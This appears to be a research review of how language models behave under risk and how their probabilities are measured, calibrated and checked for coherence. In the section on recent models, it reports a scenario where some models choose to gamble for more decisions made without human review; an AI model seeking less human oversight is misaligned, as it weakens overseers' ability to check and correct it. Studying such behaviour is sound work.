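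Rewording the question changed the measured risk attitude. Putting the options in a compact list lowered Ministral's β from 0.0114 to 0.0043 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.0091 to 0.0002. Llama's change is far larger than the fourfold difference between models in the main test. When these small models answer without reasoning, β depends on the prompt as well as the model, so it doesn't measure a stable preference.

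Another way to change the presentation is to give the odds in words, as people often do. Wang, Lin and colleagues first measured what percentage each model took each of 14 phrases to mean. They had the model choose between a stated chance of a prize and a chance described in words, such as "somewhat unlikely". They then took the phrase to mean the percentage at which the model picked each option half the time. The models ranked the phrases in much the same order, although the exact percentages differed.

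The researchers then replaced the percentages in the lotteries with the closest phrases. Estimates of σ stayed fairly stable for most models, but λ and γ shifted more, with no clear pattern. The estimates changed a lot for small models such as Mistral 7B and less for Qwen2.5 32B. Some of the change may have occurred because the phrases only approximated the original percentages.

Several recent models are much more stable. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. They tried 68 rewordings and also varied the order of the options, the answer format and whether the model saw all the sure amounts at once.

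With the most extreme fifth of the rewordings excluded, none of these changes moved the certainty equivalent of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash by more than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5's moved by up to 1.5 tokens. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but the paper's figures measure variation and Opus 5's are the highest, which makes it the least stable.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models have become more stable because they increasingly solve these problems by calculating expected value, which gives the same answer regardless of the question's wording. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, compared with 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10, but the sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles against 9 tokens and takes a sure 10 comes out at about 9.5. GPT-5.6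 is therefore effectively risk-neutral. Earlier models also came closer to expected value when they could write out their reasoning, which fits this explanation.

### A bias, or attention to context?

Framing effects can be much larger when a gamble comes with a story. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested both with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. It had two versions, one describing a chance to gain something and the other a threat of loss. Each model answered each version 25 times.

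If the models followed prospect theory, they would choose the sure option less often when facing a loss.

| Scenario | Chose the sure option: gain version | Chose the sure option: loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
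| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |

The pattern appears in the championship game and the military scenarios but reverses in the career scenario. Payne emphasises the military results in the abstract, although the effect was by far the largest in the championship game.

Payne concludes that the models absorbed human biases from the language they learned. Human writing contains many examples of people taking desperate risks when they are losing, and a model trained on it could learn the same pattern. The reasoning model o3 calculated expected values in about 85% of its decisions in the military scenarios, but it still took more risks in the loss versions.

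The models may instead have responded to real differences between the situations. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied with two minutes left. A sure half-point lead would win if nobody scored again, while the riskiest option has only a 25% chance of producing a lead. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so protecting the score means losing. A good coach would also play safe in the first case and attack in the second. The military versions differ too, since one describes an occupation of the country's own territory and the other an opportunity to expand its control.

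All three options have an expected value of 0.5 points, so it is hard to call any of these choices a mistake. Only the story gives a model a reason to prefer one option over another.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, without a story. Both models almost always answered that the options were equal, and the framing effect disappeared. When Payne made them choose, they took the sure option every time. These results may not show that language causes the bias, because o3's answers refer to a linear value function, which makes a decision-maker risk-neutral by definition. If the prompt supplied that function, "equal" was the only correct answer, and the test couldn't have revealed a framing effect.

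Models may absorb human attitudes to risk, but they do not copy them accurately. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of real survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing, and asked the models to choose between lotteries as each person would. Both models were more risk-averse than the respondents, though o1-mini, a reasoning model, came closer to the real answers. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, both were less accurate in Chinese than in English. Both models are now old.

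### How recent models weigh the stakes

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether a model's caution depends on who receives the payoff. Five of nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself to 7.76 when it chose for a human. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same way for every recipient. The extra caution for humans could be a reasonable guess about what people want, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that such guesses can be too cautious.

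Even GPT-5.6 Sol became more cautious with large sums of money. The gambles had expected values from $10 to $10 million, and each paid either half or one and a half times that amount. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the risk. Claude Sonnet 5 would accept about 10% less at $10 and 24% less at $10 million.

The researchers warn that a test with small sums may therefore not predict how a model will handle large ones. That is a practical problem, but the pattern isn't necessarily irrational. A person with $100,000 in savings whose utility is the square root of their total wealth would also be almost risk-neutral at $10, and would give up about 7% at $10 million.

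The models differed most when realistic scenarios replaced abstract gambles. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 scenarios. In one, a teachers' pension fund could take a steady 6% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. In a sample answer, Opus 5 noted that the gamble's average return was higher, at 7%, but chose the steady return because a shortfall would hurt retirees who could not make up the loss, which is the kind of reason a utility curve represents.

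In another scenario, an AI system chooses how many of its decisions it may make without human review. In sample answers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared a guaranteed 34 decisions in 100 with the gamble's average of 45, and chose the gamble. Opus 5, offered a guaranteed 14 against the same gamble, took the 14 and explained that more independence was not a goal in itself. Expected value is a good guide only if a larger number is better and twice the number is twice as good, and the scenario includes neither assumption.

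Mikaelson and colleagues found that most older models also calculated expected values, usually correctly, but more often chose against them because of the story. Even among answers that followed expected value, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model decides, so these counts are only suggestive. They raise the possibility that some models became more consistent partly by ignoring details that should matter.

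The main comparison excludes Claude Opus 5.5 because a safety filter blocked many of its answers. In the scenario about independent decisions, it gave no answer 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

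## Getting a probability out of a model: percentages, odds and stakes

Unlike the gambles in the previous section, most real bets do not come with stated odds, so the model has to supply the probability. The result depends on how researchers measure it. They can read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers, or repeat a question and count how often the answers agree. They can also ask for a percentage, betting odds or a stake. Most tests ask how likely the model's own answer to a factual question is to be right, because researchers can check these answers immediately.

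### Token probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. When a question has options labelled A to D, researchers can read the probabilities of the four letters and treat the highest as the model's confidence in that answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues also showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and read the probability of the word "true".

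Token probabilities are usually well calibrated in base models, which have had only pre-training. Companies then train these models to follow instructions and hold conversations, which makes calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-trained versions of six open models on exam questions from 57 subjects. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. Instruction training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the calibration error by 13.1 points. Using the chat format, as ordinary users do, added another 2.7 points to the error.

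Token probabilities also describe only the next token. If a model has just written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence. Token probabilities can be far too high even without written reasoning. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) found a median token probability above 99.5% for GPT-4-turbo on two sets of reasoning questions, although the model got only about two thirds of the answers right.

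Many companies withhold their models' token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could get none for OpenAI's o3, and for GPT-4o they could get only those of the five most likely tokens.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Anyone who can use a model can estimate its confidence by asking it the same question many times. If 14 of 20 answers agree, the model's confidence is 70%. This method suits models that reason before answering, because each attempt can follow a different line of reasoning. But it requires many runs, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will have a measured confidence of 100%.

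Agreement between runs also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. Pawitan and Holmes set it to zero, so the models nearly always picked the most likely token, and only about 1% of the answers changed between runs. Judged by agreement, the models would have seemed nearly certain, although about a third of their answers were wrong.

Pawitan and Holmes instead asked the models to think again, assuming that a confident model would keep its answer. The results depended heavily on the wording. On 187 questions about causes, Mistral Large 2 kept 13% of its answers when simply told to think again carefully, and 98% when the researchers first asked for its confidence and then explained that they always ask for a double check.

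When challenged on its answers to a set of logic questions, GPT-4-turbo corrected 98% of its wrong answers but abandoned 83% of its right ones. A user who challenged only the wrong answers would overestimate how well it corrects itself.

### Stated percentages

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number from 0 to 100. In 2022, Lin and colleagues showed that fine-tuning could teach a model to state probabilities that tracked its accuracy. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that chatbots' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

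Later comparisons of token probabilities with stated probabilities are mixed. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model judged which of two answers was better in 490 pairs. Where its token probabilities for one answer averaged 98%, that answer was better only 61% of the time. Its stated probabilities were less overconfident. Where they averaged 88%, the answer was better 76% of the time. But in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026), a form of token probability gave better results than repeated answers or stated confidence on questions with compound answers.

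Stated percentages are coarse. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) found that each of six models used just three values for at least 78% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. Its overall accuracy was 78%, so a score of 100 seems to have been very little evidence that an answer was right. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that Gemini usually gave its right answers higher scores than its wrong ones.

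Confidence scores from small models can be even less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output scores close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right.

Changing the question helps a little. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' answers still clustered near the top. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that Xiong and colleagues reduced calibration error by asking for several possible answers with a probability for each. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) asked separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not. If a model gives 70% and 40%, the second number implies a 60% chance that the event will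 happen, and the average is 65%.

The question also has to make clear what the number refers to. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and rated their overall confidence in the forecast. The probabilities were roughly calibrated, but the overall ratings were useful only for ranking forecasts. The result given the highest probability occurred in 73% of the matches with the highest ratings and 50% of those with the lowest.

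A model's stated confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers as either the model's own or the user's, and the models' stated percentages averaged 18 points higher for answers presented as their own. The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is, which reduced the calibration error. But they asked about all four options for each question, three of which were always wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced the error.

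### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right.

That average depends on the mix of questions, because the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect. The table shows the effect for three of the models.

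| Test | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4: confidence | Claude Sonnet 4: accuracy | o3: confidence | o3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 86% | 36% | 71% | 45% | 82% | 97% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% | 85% | 92% | 84% | 83% | 86% |
| Science questions | 92% | 97% | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| Reading comprehension | 79% | 93% | 83% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
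| Judging supplied answers | 76% | 52% | 96% | 52% | 54% | 52% |

The logic puzzles were hard for GPT-4o and easy for o3, but GPT-4o gave higher confidence ratings, so someone who trusted the more confident model would have picked the less accurate one. In the last test, "accuracy" is the share of supplied answers that were true, which was about half. The prompt described these answers as the model's own, so the effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found may have raised the model's confidence.

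These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval. In a typical question, the model estimates the age at which a 25-year-old American man will die, and how likely that estimate is to be within 5 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from US life tables. When the estimate had to be within 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

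If confidence responds only loosely to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so the effect doesn't require any special bias towards confidence. In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence rose almost point for point with difficulty, which means that its confidence hardly changed.

Models that reason before answering did much better. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. Some may have memorized the life tables. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 showed strong signs of using specific values from the tables in about 71% of their answers. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also well calibrated, and only one of its 751 answers showed strong signs of this.

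*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models on 200 multiple-choice questions that were written for the benchmark and kept private. A quarter were about facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was more recent than several of the others.

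The researchers describe these scores as a measure of calibration, but the Brier score also improves with accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.17 even if it had claimed certainty every time. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is a more direct measure. By that measure, Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so overconfidence is common but not universal.

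Researchers can also ask a model to estimate its score on a whole test. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and four chatbots to do this before and after each test. People lowered their estimates afterwards if they had done badly, but the chatbots generally did not. In a game of identifying sketches, Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 out of 20 right, but it averaged fewer than one. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

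### Confidence as readiness to commit

A model's stated probability may measure something besides its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a later step, each model saw its answer again and either committed to it by showing it to a fictitious user or abstained by replying "I don't know". Nothing in the first step mentioned this choice.

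Kumaran measured how well the ratings predicted correctness by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Kumaran then compared answers the model committed to with answers it withheld in the same way, to measure how well the ratings predicted commitment. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, the ratings predicted commitment better than correctness by 16 points on average. Token probabilities did not reliably predict one better than the other.

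This gap could appear even if confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model commits whenever its confidence is above 60%, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly, but not whether the answer is correct, because some answers rated at 90% are wrong.

To rule this out, Kumaran took the ratings from the four models that did not reason first and removed the part that token probabilities could explain. If the ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. On the labelled rating scale, it still predicted commitment, with a median of 64%, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 49%.

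Tests of the internal activity of one model, Gemma 4, support the same conclusion. The model's activity just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining, predicted its later decision on whether to abstain with a score of 94%, but predicted whether its answer was correct with a score of only 66%.

The gap was just as large in the four reasoning models. But token probabilities are a poor guide to the strength of a reasoning model's evidence, so removing their influence is a weaker test for these models. Staking money on an answer also commits the model to it, so a stake could have the same weakness as a stated percentage.

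### Stated odds

Asking a model for odds is close to Ramsey's and de Finetti's method of measuring belief by the price of a bet. Pawitan and Holmes asked three models for fair odds on their own answers to the 187 questions about causes. The prompt explained that another person could take either side of the bet.

GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers, and for 81% with a shorter prompt. On these yes-or-no questions, 1:1 odds mean the answer is no better than a guess. But GPT-4o got 67% of the answers right, and it gave 40% of them a confidence score of at least 95 out of 100.

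The researchers suspect that GPT-4o misunderstood the question, partly because it kept 96% of its answers after giving even odds. That is weak evidence, since a bettor who thinks both answers are equally likely gains nothing by switching. The conflict between the even odds and the model's confidence scores is stronger evidence. The model may have misunderstood because people often use "fair odds" to mean even odds.

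The other two models seem to have interpreted odds in opposite ways. GPT-4-turbo gave even odds (1:1) 22% of the time and odds below 1 the rest of the time, while Mistral nearly always gave odds above 1. Gamblers can write the same 80% chance as 4:1 on or 1:4 against, so Pawitan and Holmes inverted all the odds below 1 to make the models comparable. Even then, the odds were significantly related to accuracy only for GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle odds better, but asking for a probability and converting it to odds is still safer.

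### Play-money stakes

To elicit a probability through stakes, the experimenter sets the odds and the model decides how much to risk. But if the model bets on its own answers, the bet can affect which answers it gives. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes this problem in experiments with people.

The Brier score is proper, meaning that people maximise their expected score by stating their honest probability, but it does not reward them for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a multiple-choice question has one plainly wrong option and three that are equally likely to be right. A person earns £1 for a right answer. They also state a probability *x* that their answer is right and receive £10 × (1 − (*x* − *y*)²), where *y* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who picks a plausible option and honestly states 33% expects to earn £0.33 + £7.78 = £8.11.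 Someone who picks the plainly wrong option and states 0% earns £10 for certain.

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) avoids this problem by having models bet on other models' answers. Six models answered 100 maths and logic questions. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max then predicted whether each answer was right. They saw the question and a short description of the model that had answered it, but not the model's name.

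In half of the runs, the three models only made predictions. In the other half, they also started with 1,000,000 fictional coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. In both halves, they received the results after each of four rounds. Each half had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

The predictions were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.089). The betting runs were less accurate in the first round (75.3% compared with 79.4%), but did better in each later round and reached 87.2% in the last.

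Four of the answering models were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Always predicting that the four strong models would be right and the two weak ones wrong, whatever the question, would have scored 86.2%, higher than either group's overall score. The betting models may therefore have improved over the rounds because they gradually learned which answering models were weak.

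Larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco interprets this as a clear signal of confidence, but some of the pattern could come from timing. The average bankroll grew from 1 million coins at the start to 4.3 million before the last round. A model that ignored its confidence and divided its whole bankroll equally would have staked about 7,000 coins per bet in the first round and 29,000 in the last. Accuracy also rose from round to round, so larger stakes would have coincided with more accurate predictions anyway. Timing can't explain the 98.8% accuracy of the largest bets, though, because it is well above the average for any round.

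The stakes were also a poor way to maximise profit. At even odds, a stake of *s* on a prediction that has a probability *p* of being right has an expected profit of

*ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = (2*p* − 1)*s*.

If *p* is above 0.5, every extra coin staked adds to the expected profit, so the best stake is the maximum. If the only limit were the cap of 100,000 coins, a model maximising expected profit would stake all 100,000 whether *p* was 51% or 99%, and its stakes would reveal only which side it favoured.

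Todasco's rules complicate this slightly, because the stakes in a round could not add up to more than the bankroll. With 1,000,000 coins and 150 bets in the first round, a model could afford only about ten maximum bets. To maximise expected profit, it should have placed those on its ten surest predictions and staked one coin on nearly everything else. Because the models instead placed thousands of medium-sized bets, their stakes conveyed degrees of confidence. A bettor who wanted to protect the bankroll would have good reason to vary the stakes, but the goal in the prompt was the largest possible balance.

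The experiment doesn't show whether stakes reveal more than percentages, because the models that did not bet gave only yes-or-no predictions. A stake and a percentage both contain more information than a "yes", but a percentage is easier to interpret, because a stake of 14,800 coins does not correspond to any particular probability.

### Wagers for combining forecasts

Varying the stake makes sense if the payout rule rewards it. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) presents such a rule for combining the forecasts of several models. Each model reports a probability and a wager, and an operator averages the probabilities, weighting each by its wager. If one model reports 90% with a wager of 0.4 and another reports 60% with a wager of 0.2, the combined forecast is 80%.

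Once the outcome is known, each model receives

*w* × (*S* − *B* − *cw*),

where *w* is its wager, *S* is its score and *B* is a score for the other models. The scores come from the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better. The last term, *cw*, is a charge that grows with the wager, and the operator chooses *c*. A model therefore gains if it beats the others by more than the charge and loses otherwise.

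If a model's expected advantage over the others is *A*, its expected payout is *wA* − *cw*², which is highest when *w* = *A*/(2*c*). With *c* set at 0.25, the best wager is 0.2 for an expected advantage of 0.1 and 0.4 for an advantage of 0.2. A model with a negative expected advantage should wager nothing, which gives its forecast no weight. Without the charge *cw*², the expected payout would be *wA*, and the best wager would be either nothing or the maximum, as it is for a single bet in Todasco's game. Luo and colleagues point out the same all-or-nothing problem in an older wagering mechanism.

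The rule also encourages honest forecasts, because a model's own forecast affects *S* but not *B*, and the Brier score is strictly proper. But winnings and losses may not balance, so the operator may have to cover a shortfall. The shortfall has a fixed limit no matter how many models take part.

The wager measures a model's expected advantage over the others, not its confidence. If all the models put an event at 95%, none has an expected advantage, so none has a reason to wager. But if one model has private information that the chance is 50% while the others still say 95%, then by its own estimate its expected Brier score is 0.25 and theirs is about 0.45. It should wager heavily, even though it rates the event as equally likely to happen or not. Luo and colleagues built a set of forecasting questions, BayesX, to test cases in which the best-informed model may also be the least certain.

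In the experiments, a small network attached to each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters used the model's internal activity to choose a wager. Each network learned from its own model's payouts, without access to the other models' forecasts or wagers. The combined forecasts performed about as well as those from methods that train a central system to weight the models.

The models' forecasts came from their token probabilities and did not change during training. The experiments therefore show that a small network can learn when its model is likely to beat the others, but they do not test whether payouts would lead a model to report its probabilities honestly. Luo and colleagues prove that payouts lead to honest reporting, but their proof covers only participants that maximise their expected payout.

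## Whether a model's probabilities fit together

If two of a model's probabilities contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and we can tell this before knowing the outcome. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and, when asked separately, puts the chance of a dry day at 50%. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%.

A model with these contradictory probabilities will accept bets that guarantee it a loss, if it treats the probabilities as fair prices. Someone can sell it one bet for 60p that pays £1 if it rains, and another for 50p that pays £1 if it stays dry. The model pays £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 100%, the other person could have profited by buying both bets from the model instead.

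### De Finetti's theorem

A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. De Finetti's theorem states that, for a finite set of events whose logical relations are known, a set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If some distribution fits all the prices, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that won in every possible outcome would have an expected value above zero, so there isn't one. It is harder to prove the other direction, that when no distribution fits, some combination of bets wins in every possible outcome.

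This lets researchers test a model without knowing outcomes, even on events that are years away. In their September 2026 study, Andrews and Sarkar take the other side of a model's bets and calculate how much they could be sure of winning.

### From prices to a guaranteed profit

They start with a set of events and list the most specific outcomes those events can distinguish. In their main test, the outcomes are four ranges for a share's return on the next trading day. The return, *z*, is measured in units of the share's recent standard deviation, and the ranges meet at −1, 0 and 1. An event is any combination of ranges, such as "*z* is between −1 and 1". There are 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one.

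The model's probability *p*ᵢ for event *i* becomes the price of a bet. A bet with stake *b*ᵢ costs *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ and pays *b*ᵢ if the event happens, so "stake" here means the amount the bet pays, not the amount the bettor risks. A negative stake means selling the bet. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens under outcome *j*, and 0 otherwise. The net result of all the bets under outcome *j* is

Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ).

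A computer then looks for the stakes that make the worst outcome as good as possible:

profit = max over *b* of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite, since otherwise the bettor could double it by doubling every bet. A profit of zero means the probabilities are coherent.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that *z* would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the whole range from −1 to 1. The bettor buys a bet on each half of the range and sells a bet on the whole range, with each bet paying a third of a unit if it wins. The two purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722, which leaves 0.0111. If *z* falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased bets pays exactly what the bettor owes on the bet sold. If *z* falls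 outside the range, none of the bets pays, so the bettor keeps the 0.0111 in either case.

Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit equals the size of the smallest change that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest adjustment to any single probability. In the example, raising the probability of each part by 0.0111 and lowering that of the whole by the same amount closes the gap of 0.0334. A profit of 0.01 therefore means that at least one answer has to change by one percentage point or more.

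### Fifteen models and the stock market

The researchers drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two shares for each day. For each share, they showed every model the last 60 daily returns without naming the company. They asked about each event in a separate session, because users of a deployed model also ask their questions separately. The whole study, including its variations, took 365,100 queries.

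The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.0021. The models gave four decimal places, so rounding can't explain even this low average. Its profit reached 0.01 on only six of the 100 stock-days. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.1994, so making its answers coherent would typically require moving at least one by about 20 percentage points. A model that answered 50% to all 14 questions would have a profit of 0.25.

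Brier scores fall in a much narrower range, from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because daily returns are hard to predict. A forecaster who gave each of the four ranges 25%, and added these up to get probabilities for the other events, would score 0.214 whatever the market did. The worst model did slightly worse than that, and the best did only modestly better. The narrow range is therefore weak evidence that accuracy varies less than coherence in general.

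The rankings by coherence and accuracy still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Differences in profit were statistically reliable for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for differences in Brier score. Some of the models may have seen the period's stock prices in training, which could have helped their accuracy.

GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when events were linked to one another. When the researchers asked about two shares and added questions such as whether both would fall sharply, the profit rose by 0.0024. Adding events can never lower this measure, so they also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were logically linked. Profits were higher for the more closely linked sets, by 0.0010 for two shares and 0.0021 for two days. This is also unsurprising, because the probabilities in those sets must satisfy an extra equation,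 and any imprecise forecaster will violate some of these equations.

### Small changes to the question

The prompt mattered more. The researchers varied it for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the 14 events the same:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Adding how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Telling the model to count those frequencies and then adjust them | Much higher |
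| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
| Asking about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Averaging up to five answers | Slightly lower |

The headline result is the most worrying for ordinary use because people who ask for forecasts usually include details like these. More information can improve each answer but make the answers less consistent with each other.

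*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model that sees all the options together can make its probabilities add up by simple arithmetic. This is useful to someone who needs a consistent set of answers. But it isn't evidence that the model would be coherent if asked about each option separately, so asking about everything at once may only hide the incoherence.

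Irrelevant remarks also raised the profit, in some cases by a factor of about ten. The largest increases came when the user said they felt optimistic, or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% also had a significant effect.

A small shift in every answer would be enough to do this, even if no single answer looked odd. If the remark about 70% moved each probability a twentieth of the way towards 70%, four ranges that had added up to 100% would add up to 109%. A bettor who sold a quarter of a unit on each range would then be sure of a profit of 0.0225, about 11 times GPT-OSS-120B's normal average.

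### A pull towards the middle

A similar pull may affect answers even without a misleading remark. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked two GPT and two LLaMA-2 models about 24 pairs of events in 2025. Half the pairs were about the weather in England, and the rest were about politics, technology and society. For each pair, the models gave separate probabilities for the events and their combinations.

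The researchers added and subtracted these answers in combinations that equal zero for any coherent forecaster. One example is the chance of a rainy day, plus the chance of a day that is cold but not rainy, minus the chance of a day that is rainy or cold. When more terms were added than subtracted, the totals were usually positive, and they grew as the difference increased. People show the same pattern. Random errors would not produce it, because they would cancel out over many questions. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

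Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgement. A person imagines *N* cases, counts how many include the event, and combines the count with a prior expectation centred on 50%. If the person's underlying probability is θ and β measures the strength of the prior, the average answer is

[*N* / (*N* + 2β)] θ + β / (*N* + 2β).

With *N* = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Underlying probabilities of 40% for rain, 30% for cold without rain and 70% for either are coherent, but the formula turns them into 42%, 34% and 66%. The first two now add up to 76%, which is 10 points more than the third, because their sum includes the added 0.1 twice and the third includes it only once.

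The formula fits the pattern, but so would many other forms of pull towards the middle, including a model that always answers 50%. The formula also can't explain every error. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, the whole exceeded the parts, but the formula predicts the opposite. The researchers suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict the next word, but this is a conjecture.

Newer models don't share a common direction of error either. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them with short files of evidence. In one, three news sources of uncertain reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. Each model estimates the chance of closure, the chance that a particular source is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful or careless. By the law of total probability, the first number must equal the average of the last two, weighted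 by the chances that the source is careful or careless. The correct values are 30.7% for closure and 25.8% for a careful source, with closure at 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if not:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed this equality by only 1.5 and 1.9 points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent, missed by the equivalent of about 9 points near 50%. Haiku's direct estimates tended to be higher than its own weighted averages, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's tended to be lower. All seven models did well on simple calculations when every number was supplied. Most of the errors came from longer chains of claims or from evidence described in words.

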